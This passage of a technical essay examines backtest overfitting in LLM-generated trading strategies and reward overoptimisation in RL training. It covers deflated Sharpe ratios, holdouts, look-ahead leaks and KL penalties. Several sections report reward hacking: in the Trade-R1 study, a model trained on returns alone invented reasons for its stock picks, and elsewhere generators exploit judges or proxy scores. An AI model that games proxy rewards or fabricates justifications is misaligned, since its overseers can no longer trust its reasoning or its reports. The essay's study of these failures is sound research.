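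Novy-Marx's warning about combined signals applies to AlphaGen's training score, but the test years offer some protection. In one example, the weighted difference between two formulas with a correlation of 0.97 had an IC of 0.046 in the test years, more than the sum of their separate ICs. It still predicted returns, even though a search would be expected to fit noise in small differences between similar signals. For each set of formulas, the published comparison uses the best of four pool sizes, which would inflate the results somewhat if the researchers chose the size using the test years.

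The price data may also contain some look-ahead. Yu and colleagues adjusted all past prices for dividends paid up to January 2023, after the test had ended. A stock that paid large dividends in 2022 therefore has a lower recorded price in 2020 than traders saw at the time. The adjustment does not matter for formulas that divide one price by another, but several formulas in the published example depend on price levels, including one that subtracts 30 from the day's lowest price. The effect on the reported accuracy is unknown.

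Alpha-R1 keeps its return model fixed, partly to stop the reward from shifting during training. Jiang and colleagues estimated that model's weight for each formula from 2020 to 2023 data, then trained the language model on 2024 data and tested it on 2025 data. The reward was the portfolio's return above the index after fees, reduced when a judge found faults in the reasoning. For comparison with the S&P 500 result, holding the index returned 19.3% and the untrained model returned 12.9%. But the test covers only one year, and the result falls short of the usual standard of proof when measured by the deflated Sharpe ratio, which corrects for the number of variants tried.

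### Trading-R1: market outcomes as labels

In *Trading-R1*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to write an investment analysis and choose one of five ratings, from strong sell to strong buy. To set the correct rating for each day, the researchers calculated the stock's returns over the following 3, 7 and 15 days, divided them by recent volatility, and combined them with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The top 15% of results became strong buys and the bottom 3% strong sells. They then used GRPO to reward the model for matching these ratings, for a clear structure and for supporting its claims with quotations.

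Buys or strong buys made up 47% of the labels, and sells or strong sells made up 15%. Xiao and colleagues chose this split to reflect the long-term rise of large US companies. They acknowledge that training on such companies during the rising market of 2024 and 2025 biased the model towards buying.

In simulated trading from June to August 2024, the finished model's returns ranked first among the language models tested for Nvidia, Microsoft and a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and second for Apple, Amazon and Meta. The results compare it only with other language models, not with holding each stock, so they do not separate skill from the market's general rise.

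The test months also fall within the period that supplied the training data, January 2024 to May 2025. Xiao and colleagues held those three months out, but an input dated September 2024 could include up to a month of earlier news and 200-day average prices, both of which draw on data from the summer test months. The model could therefore have learned about the test period during training, even though the simulated trades used only data available on each day.

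### Trade-R1: returns rose while reasoning got worse

*Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens to a language model's reasoning when its only reward is the market return. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on daily summaries of news and market data about Chinese A-shares, the shares of mainland companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The training data covered July 2024 to June 2025, and the test data covered July to October 2025.

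Each prompt combined a day's summary with one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for reliable dividends or companies recovering from trouble. The model wrote its reasoning and chose stocks. The reward was the chosen stocks' return over the next ten days, minus the return of the CSI 300 and trading costs of 0.15% each way. GRPO compared eight outputs for each prompt.

A judge, Doubao-seed-1.8, checked whether passages from the news supported the reasoning, whether the decision followed from the reasoning, and whether the passages supported the decision. The average of its three grades is a consistency score between 0 and 1.

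The researchers also tested the trained models on US shares without further training. The table gives average returns over the four months, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Training reward | A-share return | A-share consistency | US return | US consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.60% ± 2.62 | 0.897 | 16.90% ± 4.01 | 0.774 |
| Market return only | 37.62% ± 1.77 | 0.437 | 12.63% ± 1.23 | 0.659 |
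| Return plus twice the consistency | 39.38% ± 1.19 | 0.956 | 11.40% ± 2.75 | 0.758 |
| Asymmetric product | 37.76% ± 1.65 | 0.974 | 15.34% ± 4.29 | 0.777 |

With the market-only reward, the A-share return rose by 5 percentage points, but consistency halved and the rate of invented claims rose from 1.9% to 22.5%. The model earned less on US shares than it had before training. Sun and colleagues conclude that it had learned to favour stocks that had recently risen and to invent reasons for buying them.

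The results also fit a less dramatic explanation. The market-only reward scored the model's stock choices, so nothing in training kept its explanations accurate. Its choices did better in the same market in the four months after training. The weaker US result could mean that the model had learned habits specific to Chinese shares, regardless of how well it reasoned. When the reward was the return plus twice the consistency score, the model reasoned consistently on A-shares but had the lowest US return of all, so better reasoning scores did not ensure that the gains carried over to the US market.

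The consistency score should be read with caution. On A-shares, the judge gave the original Qwen3-8B 0.897 but Claude 4 Sonnet, a much more capable model, only 0.543. The score was also part of the training reward for the last two models in the table, so their high scores may partly reflect what this judge accepts. Sun and colleagues stopped training at a preset step, and say that with longer training the model might have found ways around the judge.

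### How multiplying by consistency went wrong

Multiplying the return $r$ by the consistency score $s$ combines the two goals, but it makes the penalty for a loss smaller when the reasoning is poor. Raising consistency from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the reward for a 4% gain from 2.0 to 3.6, but lowers the reward for a 4% loss from −2.0 to −3.6.

Sun and colleagues trained a model with this product. Its consistency averaged 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones. They interpret the gap as a learned way of avoiding penalties. But the model could not know in advance which trades would lose, so it could have avoided penalties this way only where the inputs helped predict a loss. Poorly supported choices may also have been more likely to lose money, which would explain part of the gap without any penalty avoidance.

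Their proposed reward changes the multiplier according to whether the trade made money:

$$G(r,s)=\begin{cases}r\,(0.5+s), & r>0,\\ r\,(2-s), & r\le 0.\end{cases}$$

Better consistency now improves the reward on both gains and losses. Raising $s$ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the reward for a 4% gain from 4.0 to 5.6 and reduces the penalty for a 4% loss from 6.0 to 4.4. With this reward, consistency on losing trades averaged 0.966. Alpha-R1 avoids the same problem by subtracting a penalty proportional to the size of the return, whether gain or loss.

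The new formula has a different weakness, which is that it rewards risk whenever consistency is above 0.75. When consistency is perfect, it multiplies gains by 1.5 and losses by only 1. A stock that is equally likely to gain or lose 4% then has an expected return of zero but an expected reward of $(6-4)/2=1$, and a more volatile stock has a higher expected reward. In the A-share test, the largest fall from a peak was 12.0% for the model trained on this formula and 9.8% for the original model. But the fall was almost the same for the model trained on the sum of return and consistency, which has no such asymmetry, so the test does not show that training exploited the weakness.

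The proposed method's results also depended on how the judge received its evidence. The judge normally read about 10,000 tokens of selected material. When it read the full context of about 30,000 tokens instead, the trained model's A-share return was 26.45%, lower than with no training.

### How much four months can show

Sun and colleagues present the asymmetric reward as the best compromise between return and reasoning. The model trained with it had a US return of 15.34%, higher than the market-only model's 12.63% but lower than the original model's 16.90%. With five runs per model, the 2.7-point advantage over the market-only model has a standard error of about 2 points, so differences between seeds could explain it.

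The spread across seeds also understates the uncertainty. Every run traded in the same four months, so if those months happened to suit a certain kind of stock, all the runs would benefit. By the $1/\sqrt T$ rule, a Sharpe ratio measured over four months has a standard error of about 1.7. On A-shares, the original model's ratio was 2.79 and the trained models' ratios ranged from 3.03 to 3.07.

The CSI 300 gained 17.9% during the test, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.31, higher than any model's. The models earned more than the index, but took more risk for each unit of return. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes any gain that all eight outputs share, but in a rising market an output that picks stocks with a higher $\beta$ will still tend to beat its group. The published results do not include the models' $\beta$, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from taking more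 market risk.

### Strategies designed by people

Strategies that people designed have longer records after the backtest. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2016), in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, studied 215 rule-based strategies that investment banks sold to clients. Alternative beta means returns from known sources other than the general stock market, such as momentum. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio fell by 73% between the backtest and live performance. LeCompte, in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, gives the median ratios as 1.20 before launch and 0.31 after. Sharpe ratios fell by over 30 percentage points more for the most complex strategies than for the simplest, as one would expect if extra rules gave designers more ways to fit the past.

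The sample probably understates the problem, because unsuccessful products tend to disappear. *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace* reports that Sharpe ratios fell by 90% for strategies that banks had withdrawn. Neither figure includes strategies that a bank tested but never launched.

Liu found a similar decline in a larger, newer sample of 1,726 strategies from ten institutions. Liu scaled every strategy to the same volatility, then compared the last year of the backtest with the first year of live trading. The average return fell by about three-quarters, from 4.1% to 1.0%.

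Overfitting may not be the main cause of that fall. Liu compared each strategy with others of the same type, such as other momentum strategies. Against this benchmark, a good backtest was almost no help in predicting later performance, which suggests that the good backtests mostly reflected a good period for the whole type. The fall was over 4 percentage points larger for strategies launched after the best periods for their type than for those launched after the worst. Such a backtest could mislead even a designer who tested only one strategy.

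For a search, the order of the scores matters more than their level. If every Sharpe ratio fell by 73%, the strategy with the best backtest would still be the best choice. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) tested how well backtests order strategies, using 888 algorithms written by users of Quantopian, an online platform for designing trading strategies. Each algorithm had at least six months of later data. The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, a correlation below 0.16.

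Some of that weakness comes from the later data. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, so even a perfect measure of skill would have predicted it poorly. But a machine-learning model that used many features of the backtests explained 17% of the variation in later performance among algorithms it wasn't trained on, so later performance was more predictable than the backtest Sharpe ratio suggested. Volatility and the largest fall from a peak were more informative than the backtest Sharpe ratio. Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more backtests a user ran while developing an algorithm, the further its later performance fell short of the backtest.

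## Correcting a backtest for search and leaked information

The more backtests Quantopian's users ran, the further their later results fell short of the backtest, so a correction should account for how many trials preceded the reported one. The deflated Sharpe ratio does this by raising the score that the best strategy has to beat, and the probability of backtest overfitting does it by measuring whether the strategy that wins on one part of the history also does well on the rest. Neither method can detect leaked information, so researchers have to keep it out of the backtest themselves.

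### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for two sources of inflation: selection among many trials, and returns that do not follow a normal distribution. The first step is to calculate a threshold, which is roughly the Sharpe ratio that the best of $N$ worthless strategies would reach by luck:

$$S_0=\sqrt V\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1N\right)+\gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac1{Ne}\right)\right]$$

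Here $N$ is the number of trials and $V$ is the variance of their Sharpe ratios. $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below a given value, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The constants are $\gamma\approx0.577$ and $e\approx2.718$. The bracket approximates the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, the quantity $m_n$ that determines how much best-of-n inflates a score.

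The second step tests the winner's Sharpe ratio $\hat S$ against that threshold:

$$\text{DSR}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\hat S-S_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-g\hat S+\frac{k-1}{4}\hat S^2}}\right)$$

$T$ is the number of returns, $g$ is their skewness and $k$ is their kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution. Both Sharpe ratios must refer to the same period as the returns, such as a day or a month. A strategy that makes small, steady gains and occasionally takes a large loss has negative skewness and high kurtosis, and both increase the denominator. For example, with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.3, a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 12, the uncertainty in the Sharpe ratio is about a third larger than with normal returns.

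In the earlier example of 100 worthless, independent strategies tested on five years of data, the annual Sharpe ratios vary by luck alone, with a standard deviation of 0.447. For $N=100$ the bracket equals 2.53, so the threshold is about 1.13. If the best strategy has a Sharpe ratio equal to this threshold, testing it without accounting for the other 99 gives a confidence level of 99.4%, but its deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.50. The strategy would need a Sharpe ratio of about 1.87 to reach a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95, the usual standard.

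A deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio equalled the threshold would do this well only 5% of the time. It does not mean that the strategy has a 95% chance of being good.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, look at ranks instead. Their method starts from a table of returns with a row for each day and a column for each strategy tried. It then takes five steps:

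1. Cut the history into an even number of equal blocks, typically 16.
2. Use half of the blocks for selection and the other half for testing.
3. Find the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio on the selection half.
4. Rank all the strategies on the test half and note whether the winner is above or below the median.
5. Repeat for every possible choice of blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the winner falls below the median on the test half. If the strategies are unrelated noise, winning does not predict rank on the test half, so the probability averages about 50%. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a backtest when this probability is above 5%.

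They tried the method on a trading rule with 8,800 combinations of settings, such as the day of the month to buy and how long to hold. On about four years of random-walk prices, the best combination had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. This would have been significant at the 1% level in an ordinary test that ignored the other combinations, but the probability of overfitting was 55%. They then added a real effect to a new random walk by raising average returns in the first five trading days of each month. The best Sharpe ratio was only slightly higher, at 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

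Because the method uses ranks, it can mislead in both directions. If all the strategies are equally good, the one that wins on one half of the data is no more likely than the others to win on the other half, so the estimated probability of overfitting is high even though they all make money. If most strategies are terrible, a mediocre one can stay above the median in nearly every split. A researcher can therefore lower the estimate by adding strategies that are sure to fail, or by leaving out ones that did badly.

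### Screening trading agents

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cryptocurrency Trading*, Gort, Liu and colleagues (2022) used this method to reject trading agents before testing them. Each agent was a neural network that traded ten cryptocurrencies, and its reward was the change in the portfolio's value after fees. They trained the agents on prices from February to April 2022, trying 50 combinations of settings such as the learning rate. They set the limit for the probability of overfitting at 10%, then tested the agents on May and June 2022, when the market crashed twice.

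| Training algorithm | Validation method | Probability of overfitting | Verdict | Return in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ten combinations of periods | 8.0% | Accepted | −35.0% |
| PPO | Five periods in turn | 7.9% | Accepted | −55.5% |
| PPO | One later period | 17.5% | Rejected | −49.4% |
| TD3 | Ten combinations of periods | 9.6% | Accepted | −59.1% |
| SAC | Ten combinations of periods | 21.3% | Rejected | −59.5% |

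Gort and colleagues conclude that the less overfitted agents earned higher returns. The table supports this only weakly, because the agent with the lowest probability of overfitting had a larger loss than one of the rejected agents, and the TD3 agent lost almost as much as the SAC agent. All five agents would have failed under the 5% limit that Bailey and colleagues suggest. The test also covers only two months.

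Information from the test period also leaked into the experiment. The agents sold everything when an index of cryptocurrency volatility rose above 90.1. The researchers calculated that level from the two crashes in the test period, so no trader could have known it on 1 May. All the agents shared this advantage, so it matters less for comparing them with one another than for comparing the best agent with an equal holding of all ten currencies, which lost 47.8%. The probability of overfitting cannot detect this leak, because it measures only how consistently the strategies rank.

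### A search that recorded every trial

In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) applied both corrections to trading strategies invented by language models. The system recorded every strategy it evaluated, so the trial count did not depend on anyone's memory or honesty. It also accounted for commissions, spreads, borrowing costs and the effect of large orders on prices.

The first set of experiments used 453 large US stocks, with a search period of 2017 to 2021 and a final test from 2022 to 2025. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 each proposed 100 strategies. A second set used 39 exchange-traded funds covering shares, bonds, commodities, currencies and bitcoin, with a search period of 2007 to 2016 and a final test from 2017 to 2025. Gencay certified a strategy only if the 95% confidence interval for its Sharpe ratio in the final test was entirely above zero.

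GPT-4.1's best stock strategy, a contrarian rule that combined recent price moves with trading volume, had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 in the search period, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts. But after 102 recorded trials the threshold was 1.21, and the strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, below the 0.95 standard. In the final test, its Sharpe ratio dropped to 0.18. It earned 4.7% in four years, while holding all the stocks in equal amounts earned 40.8%.

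Claude Sonnet 5 did no better. Its best stock strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.44 in the search period and −0.33 afterwards. On the funds, the best strategy from a smaller search fell from 0.37 to −0.23.

The probability of overfitting and the deflated Sharpe ratio caught different failures. For the search on the funds, the probability of overfitting was 80%, a clear warning before the final test began. For GPT-4.1's stock search, only the deflated Sharpe ratio gave a warning. The probability of overfitting was just 1% because most of the other candidates lost money and the winner stayed ahead of them.

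The procedure certified none of the strategies that the models discovered, but it did certify two passive holdings. In the nine-year test on funds, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had a Sharpe ratio of 0.85 (confidence interval 0.24 to 1.53), and an equal holding of all 39 funds had a ratio of 0.71 (0.07 to 1.46). The procedure therefore does not reject everything, although those nine years were unusually good for US shares. In the four-year stock test, there was not enough evidence to certify even the passive holdings.

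A portfolio with random weights also made 23% over the nine years, after losing money in the search period. Profit on new data is therefore weak evidence of skill, even over a long test.

Gencay also tested a set of gold trading rules that people had designed before the experiment. With only one trial, there was no selection to correct for, so deflation barely changed the rules' result. They gained 34% from 2007 to 2016 but lost 13% from 2017 to 2025, when gold gained 257%.

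### Leaks that pass every statistical test

Gencay then planted a strategy that had access to the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the search period and 51.5 in the final test. The strategy had a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00, the highest possible, and passed the test for backtest overfitting.

Both tests check whether selection could explain the result, and it could not. The strategy did make money in simulated trading on real past prices. Testing it on new years of data did not expose the fault either, because that data contained the same leak. Only a comparison with live trading, or an inspection of the data available to the strategy, would have revealed it.

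A Sharpe ratio of 35 would make any analyst suspicious, but smaller leaks produce believable results. The headline rule that used evening news to trade at that afternoon's closing price earned only 0.32% per trade. Statistical corrections cannot identify either a modest leak or an extreme one.

Gencay's system prevents most look-ahead by limiting what a language model can use. The model builds each strategy from a list of approved measurements and operations, such as a stock's return over the past 252 days, rather than writing code. It can shift data to use older values but not future ones, and the list it is shown leaves out the planted feature. The system returns an error if a strategy includes anything else. A separate program executes each decision a day later, so a strategy can't trade at a price it used to make that decision.

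This is more reliable than instructing the model to avoid look-ahead, but it depends on the list being correct and covers only the data that strategies use. Gencay drew the 453 stocks from a current list of large companies, so nearly all the companies that failed or shrank are missing. A language model can also bring in information about the future that no data check will find.

### What a language model remembers

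A language model trained in 2025 has probably read that Nvidia's shares rose sharply in 2023. If it has to decide in a backtest whether to buy Nvidia in January 2023, it can answer from memory, even when the prompt contains only data from before that date. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) calls this parametric look-ahead bias, because the information is in the model's parameters. A generator trained on such a backtest could earn a higher reward by recalling past prices, without learning anything that helps predict future ones.

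In *Look-Ahead-Bench*, Benhenda (2026) measured the effect with language-model trading agents that chose monthly holdings in Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla. The models' training data covered the first test period, April to September 2021. The second period, July to December 2024, began in or after the month of each model's stated cutoff. Buying equal amounts of the five stocks and holding them earned about 25% in each period.

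DeepSeek 3.2 beat that holding by 20.7 percentage points in the first period and trailed it by 1.0 in the second. Llama 3.1 70B's lead shrank from 19.3 points to 4.0. A simple rule that bought recent winners and used no future information saw its lead fall only from 8.0 points to 5.8.

Memory may not explain the whole drop. A rule that bought recent losers also did 10.8 points worse against the passive holding in the second period than in the first, so market changes can cause large falls without any leak. Stronger evidence that memory contributed comes from three commercial models with a cutoff of January 2020, for which both periods were new. Their results relative to the passive holding changed by no more than 1.3 points between the periods. But five stocks and two half-years are too few to show how large the bias usually is.

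Hiding dates and company names is unlikely to be enough, because a model may recognise a company from other details. Li and colleagues instead try to reduce the effect of the model's memory on its answer. They run the model twice for each word of the answer, once with the financial data and once with a prompt that encourages it to recall what happened. They reduce the scores of words that the second prompt favours, and the reduction is larger when the model seems unusually confident about a particular stock on a particular date.

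In tests on five models, this lowered one model's average return for 2010 to 2020 by 67.1%. For the three larger models, it changed the average Sharpe ratio in 2025 by no more than 0.10. One would expect this pattern if the method mostly removed memories of past prices. But it can remove only what the second prompt brings out, so it does not make an old backtest equivalent to a test on new data.

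### A holdout that opens once

The most direct protection against selection is to set aside data that nobody uses until the end. This protection fails if researchers keep returning to the data. If someone tests 20 worthless strategies on the same six-month holdout and reports the best, the expected Sharpe ratio of that result is about 2.6, because each measurement has a standard error of 1.4.

*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that enforces this limit. A language model proposes rules in a fixed format, and ordinary code tests them on a discovery period and then on a validation period. To pass, a rule has to meet every requirement, including making a profit after costs and at higher costs. A person then decides whether to open the holdout. Before opening it, the system writes a permanent receipt, and the holdout counts as used even if the program crashes before producing a result.

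One rule traded options on a fund that follows the Nasdaq-100 index. On Mondays and Tuesdays, if the payment was large enough, the rule sold protection against a fall in the fund that day and bought cheaper protection to cap its losses.

| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |
| Average profit per trade, as a share of the gap between the two options' exercise prices | 5.69% | 4.82% | 0.52% |

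The rule met eight of nine requirements on the holdout but lost money in one half of the period, so Zhang rejected it. A system that accepted any rule with a validation Sharpe ratio above 3 would have approved it. The holdout lasted about six months, so the Sharpe ratio measured on it is very uncertain. The result removes the case for trading the rule but does not prove the rule has no value.

The limit applies to each candidate separately, so other candidates can still be tested on the same months of market history. Zhang's report covers about two dozen sets of experiments, several of which used options on the same dates. It lists all of them, including the failures, so readers can judge how much searching led to the two findings that met standards set in advance.

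Even this system missed a leak. Of 138 hypotheses about hourly bitcoin contracts, only one passed the formal tests, and it used trading volume from the same period it was predicting. Zhang now labels such rules as descriptive and does not count them as evidence.

### When the failures are missing

A long list of successful results can also mislead if someone has removed the failures. In *Auditing LLM Alpha-Factor Mining*, Yufeng He (2026) audited a catalogue of 1,837 formulas for predicting stock returns that language models had helped produce. An earlier analysis had presented the catalogue as a test on new data, in which every formula had a positive Sharpe ratio.

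The program that created the catalogue had dropped every formula whose Sharpe ratio on the new data was zero or negative. A saved file from an earlier stage contained 2,016 formulas, and the 368 (18%) with negative results were all missing from the catalogue. The catalogue therefore cannot be used to estimate how often formulas fail.

The audit then drew up a fixed list of 1,047 formulas from the same project, chosen by their results on older data, and tested them all on 2024 and 2025 data for 40 Chinese stocks. Of the 923 that produced usable scores, 671 had a positive average correlation with later returns and 252 (27%) had a negative one. The median correlation was 0.015. Trading volume alone had a correlation of 0.023, so a positive correlation in those years is weak evidence that a formula is useful. The audit also does not establish that 2024 and 2025 were a blind test for these formulas.

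The same project calculated average Sharpe ratios differently for two arrangements of language models. The first average, 2.43, used only the best formula from each round, while the second, 2.23, used all the formulas that the system had kept. The gap is therefore not good evidence that the first arrangement found better formulas.

### The cost of strictness

Real trading skill is often hard to distinguish from luck for many years. The table shows how long a record a strategy needs to have a roughly even chance of reaching a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95. The calculation assumes normally distributed returns and a spread between trials that comes only from luck.

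| True annual Sharpe ratio | One strategy tested | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 years | 70 years | 121 years |
| 1 | 2.7 years | 17 years | 30 years |
| 2 | 0.7 years | 4.4 years | 7.6 years |

Checking the same strategy's returns more often does not shorten these times. A firm that makes thousands of separate, slightly favourable trades can reach significance sooner because combining them raises its Sharpe ratio, but a slow strategy with a modest edge lacks this advantage. In Gencay's fund test, a trend-following rule earned 55% over nine years, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.49, and still fell short of certification. Trade-R1's four-month test was far too short to establish whether a modest edge is real.

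Five repeated searches with GPT-4.1 show the same difficulty. All five winners made money in the final stock test, with Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70, but their deflated ratios were only 0.15 to 0.29. They may have had real value or may have benefited from the same rising market as the passive holding, which had a Sharpe ratio of 0.60.

The deflated Sharpe ratio is also stricter than its 95% standard suggests. In the example with 100 worthless strategies, the best one would exceed the required Sharpe ratio of 1.87 in only about one search in 670. Requiring 1.47 would be enough to limit false discoveries to one search in 20. The test is stricter because it allows for as much variation around the expected maximum as a single strategy's Sharpe ratio would have, but the best of 100 varies less.

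Extra caution can still be worthwhile, because real markets change and backtests have flaws that the formula leaves out. GPT-4.1's contrarian strategy, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 after 102 trials, would easily have passed the less strict test, but it then earned almost nothing.

### Which trials to count

Both corrections need an accurate record of the search. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 worthless strategies on five years of data but reports testing only ten. The best of the 1,000 has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.46, while the threshold for ten trials is 0.70. If Sharpe ratios vary between trials only as much as expected by chance, a winner with a ratio of 1.46 has a deflated Sharpe ratio of just over 0.95 and passes.

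When trials are correlated, counting every one sets the threshold too high. Testing ten unrelated ideas, each in ten nearly identical versions, gives about ten chances of a lucky result. Counting 100 trials sets the five-year threshold at 1.13 when it should be about 0.70. Analysts can group similar strategies and count the groups, but the count depends on how similar two strategies must be to share a group.

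This choice could have changed Gencay's main result. The 99 valid strategies from GPT-4.1 used only 22 different combinations of measurements. Counting 22 trials, with the same spread, would have lowered the threshold for the contrarian strategy from 1.21 to about 0.93 and raised its deflated Sharpe ratio to about 0.96, enough to pass. Gencay made the cautious choice to count every trial separately, and the final test supported that choice.

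Reinforcement learning makes counting attempts harder still. A training run may score thousands of strategies, each shaped by the rewards for earlier ones, so they are not independent attempts. Bailey and colleagues advise including only the final result of each guided search in the table of returns. But the final strategy from every run has adapted to the whole training history, so it may look good on both halves of any split. The returns in the table should therefore come from periods the generator did not train on, as they did in the experiment by Gort and colleagues.

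Bailey and colleagues also warn against using the probability of overfitting to guide the search. A generator rewarded for a low value would learn to produce strategies that satisfy the test, exploiting it as another proxy score.

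## Limiting how far the generator moves

A learned evaluator's training data often came from the starting generator, so its score should remain a good guide to quality if the generator stays close to that starting point. Developers can subtract from the score a penalty for distance from the starting generator, stop training early, or draw fewer outputs in best-of-n.

### The KL penalty

The standard penalty is proportional to the KL divergence from the starting generator $\pi_0$. Training then looks for the generator that maximises

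$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r(x,y)]-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where the penalty weight $\tau$ sets the price of each nat. The solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}.$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why this is the optimum, rearrange the formula to give $\hat r=\tau\ln(\pi^*/\pi_0)+\tau\ln Z$ and substitute it into the objective. For each prompt, the objective becomes

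$$\tau\ln Z(x)-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

The optimum is the starting distribution with high-scoring outputs made more likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an output the starting generator could never produce keeps a probability of zero. Computing $Z$ requires a sum over every possible text, which is infeasible for long texts, so PPO and similar methods only approximate the optimum.

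Suppose a generator can give three answers to a prompt. The evaluator scores two correctly but gives the highest score to the third, which is worthless.

| | Starting generator | Penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer (quality 2, score 2) | 30.0% | 53.1% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary answer (quality 1, score 1) | 69.9% | 45.6% | 0.4% |
| Worthless answer (quality 0, score 4) | 0.1% | 1.3% | 90.5% |
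| Average score | 1.30 | 1.57 | 3.81 |
| Average true quality | 1.30 | 1.52 | 0.19 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.14 | 6.0 |

The worthless answer starts out 300 times rarer than the good one but scores 2 points more. With a weight of 1, those 2 points multiply its probability relative to the good answer by $e^2$, or about 7, so it stays rare. With a weight of 0.25, they multiply it by $e^8$, or about 3,000, so it becomes about 10 times as likely as the good answer. A weight of about 0.6 gives the best average quality, 1.59, but the score can't be used to find that weight because it keeps rising as the weight falls.

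*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that the penalty limits how much the generator changes but not in which direction. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because the generator is still optimising a flawed score.

### A penalty that worked like early stopping

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* tested the penalty by training a generator with several penalty weights. The gold score at any given KL divergence was the same for every weight. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, as early stopping would have.

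At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so all of the extra proxy score was error. The researchers therefore left the penalty out of their other experiments, but warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. PPO also restrains each update, which slows the growth of the divergence. This seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, and the researchers did not know why.

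Early stopping is still valuable when the alternative is training for too long. In the language-model experiment in *Correlated Proxies*, the generator's true reward started at 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the reward to 9.16, while training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The experiment did not include an unpenalised run stopped at its best point, so it does not contradict the early-stopping result.

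Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty slows training and that recent projects have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. These rewards, which check a final answer against a known one, are harder to exploit than a reward model, so the generator can move further before the score becomes misleading.

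### Heavy-tailed errors

A generator can sometimes gain a very high score without moving far in KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that this depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that for every $a>0$,

$$e^{at}\,P(X>t)\to\infty\quad\text{as }t\to\infty.$$

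The normal distribution is light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors make the starting generator's scores heavy-tailed but true quality is light-tailed, another generator can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting one. As the divergence approaches zero, the average true quality of such generators approaches a level no higher than the starting generator's.

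The proof constructs such a generator. Choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of scores above $t$ to $c/t$, leaving the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. These outputs add at least about $(c/t)\times t=c$ to the average score. The KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{1}{P(X>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, so the cost goes to zero as $t$ increases.

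For example, suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Producing scores above 1,000 in 1% of outputs raises the average by more than 10 but adds only about 0.15 nats of KL divergence. The other 99% of outputs are almost the same as before. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same change would add about 5,000 nats, and raising the average by 10 would add at least 50.

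If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then average true quality under the optimal generator grows without limit as the penalty weight falls to zero. Some of the optimisation still goes into error, but enough goes into quality to keep the average rising.

The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad generators exist, but it does not show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that a bounded reward prevents the problem. A judge's grades from 0 to 1 are bounded. But capping the reward can distort the goal when extreme outcomes are real. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap, however large.

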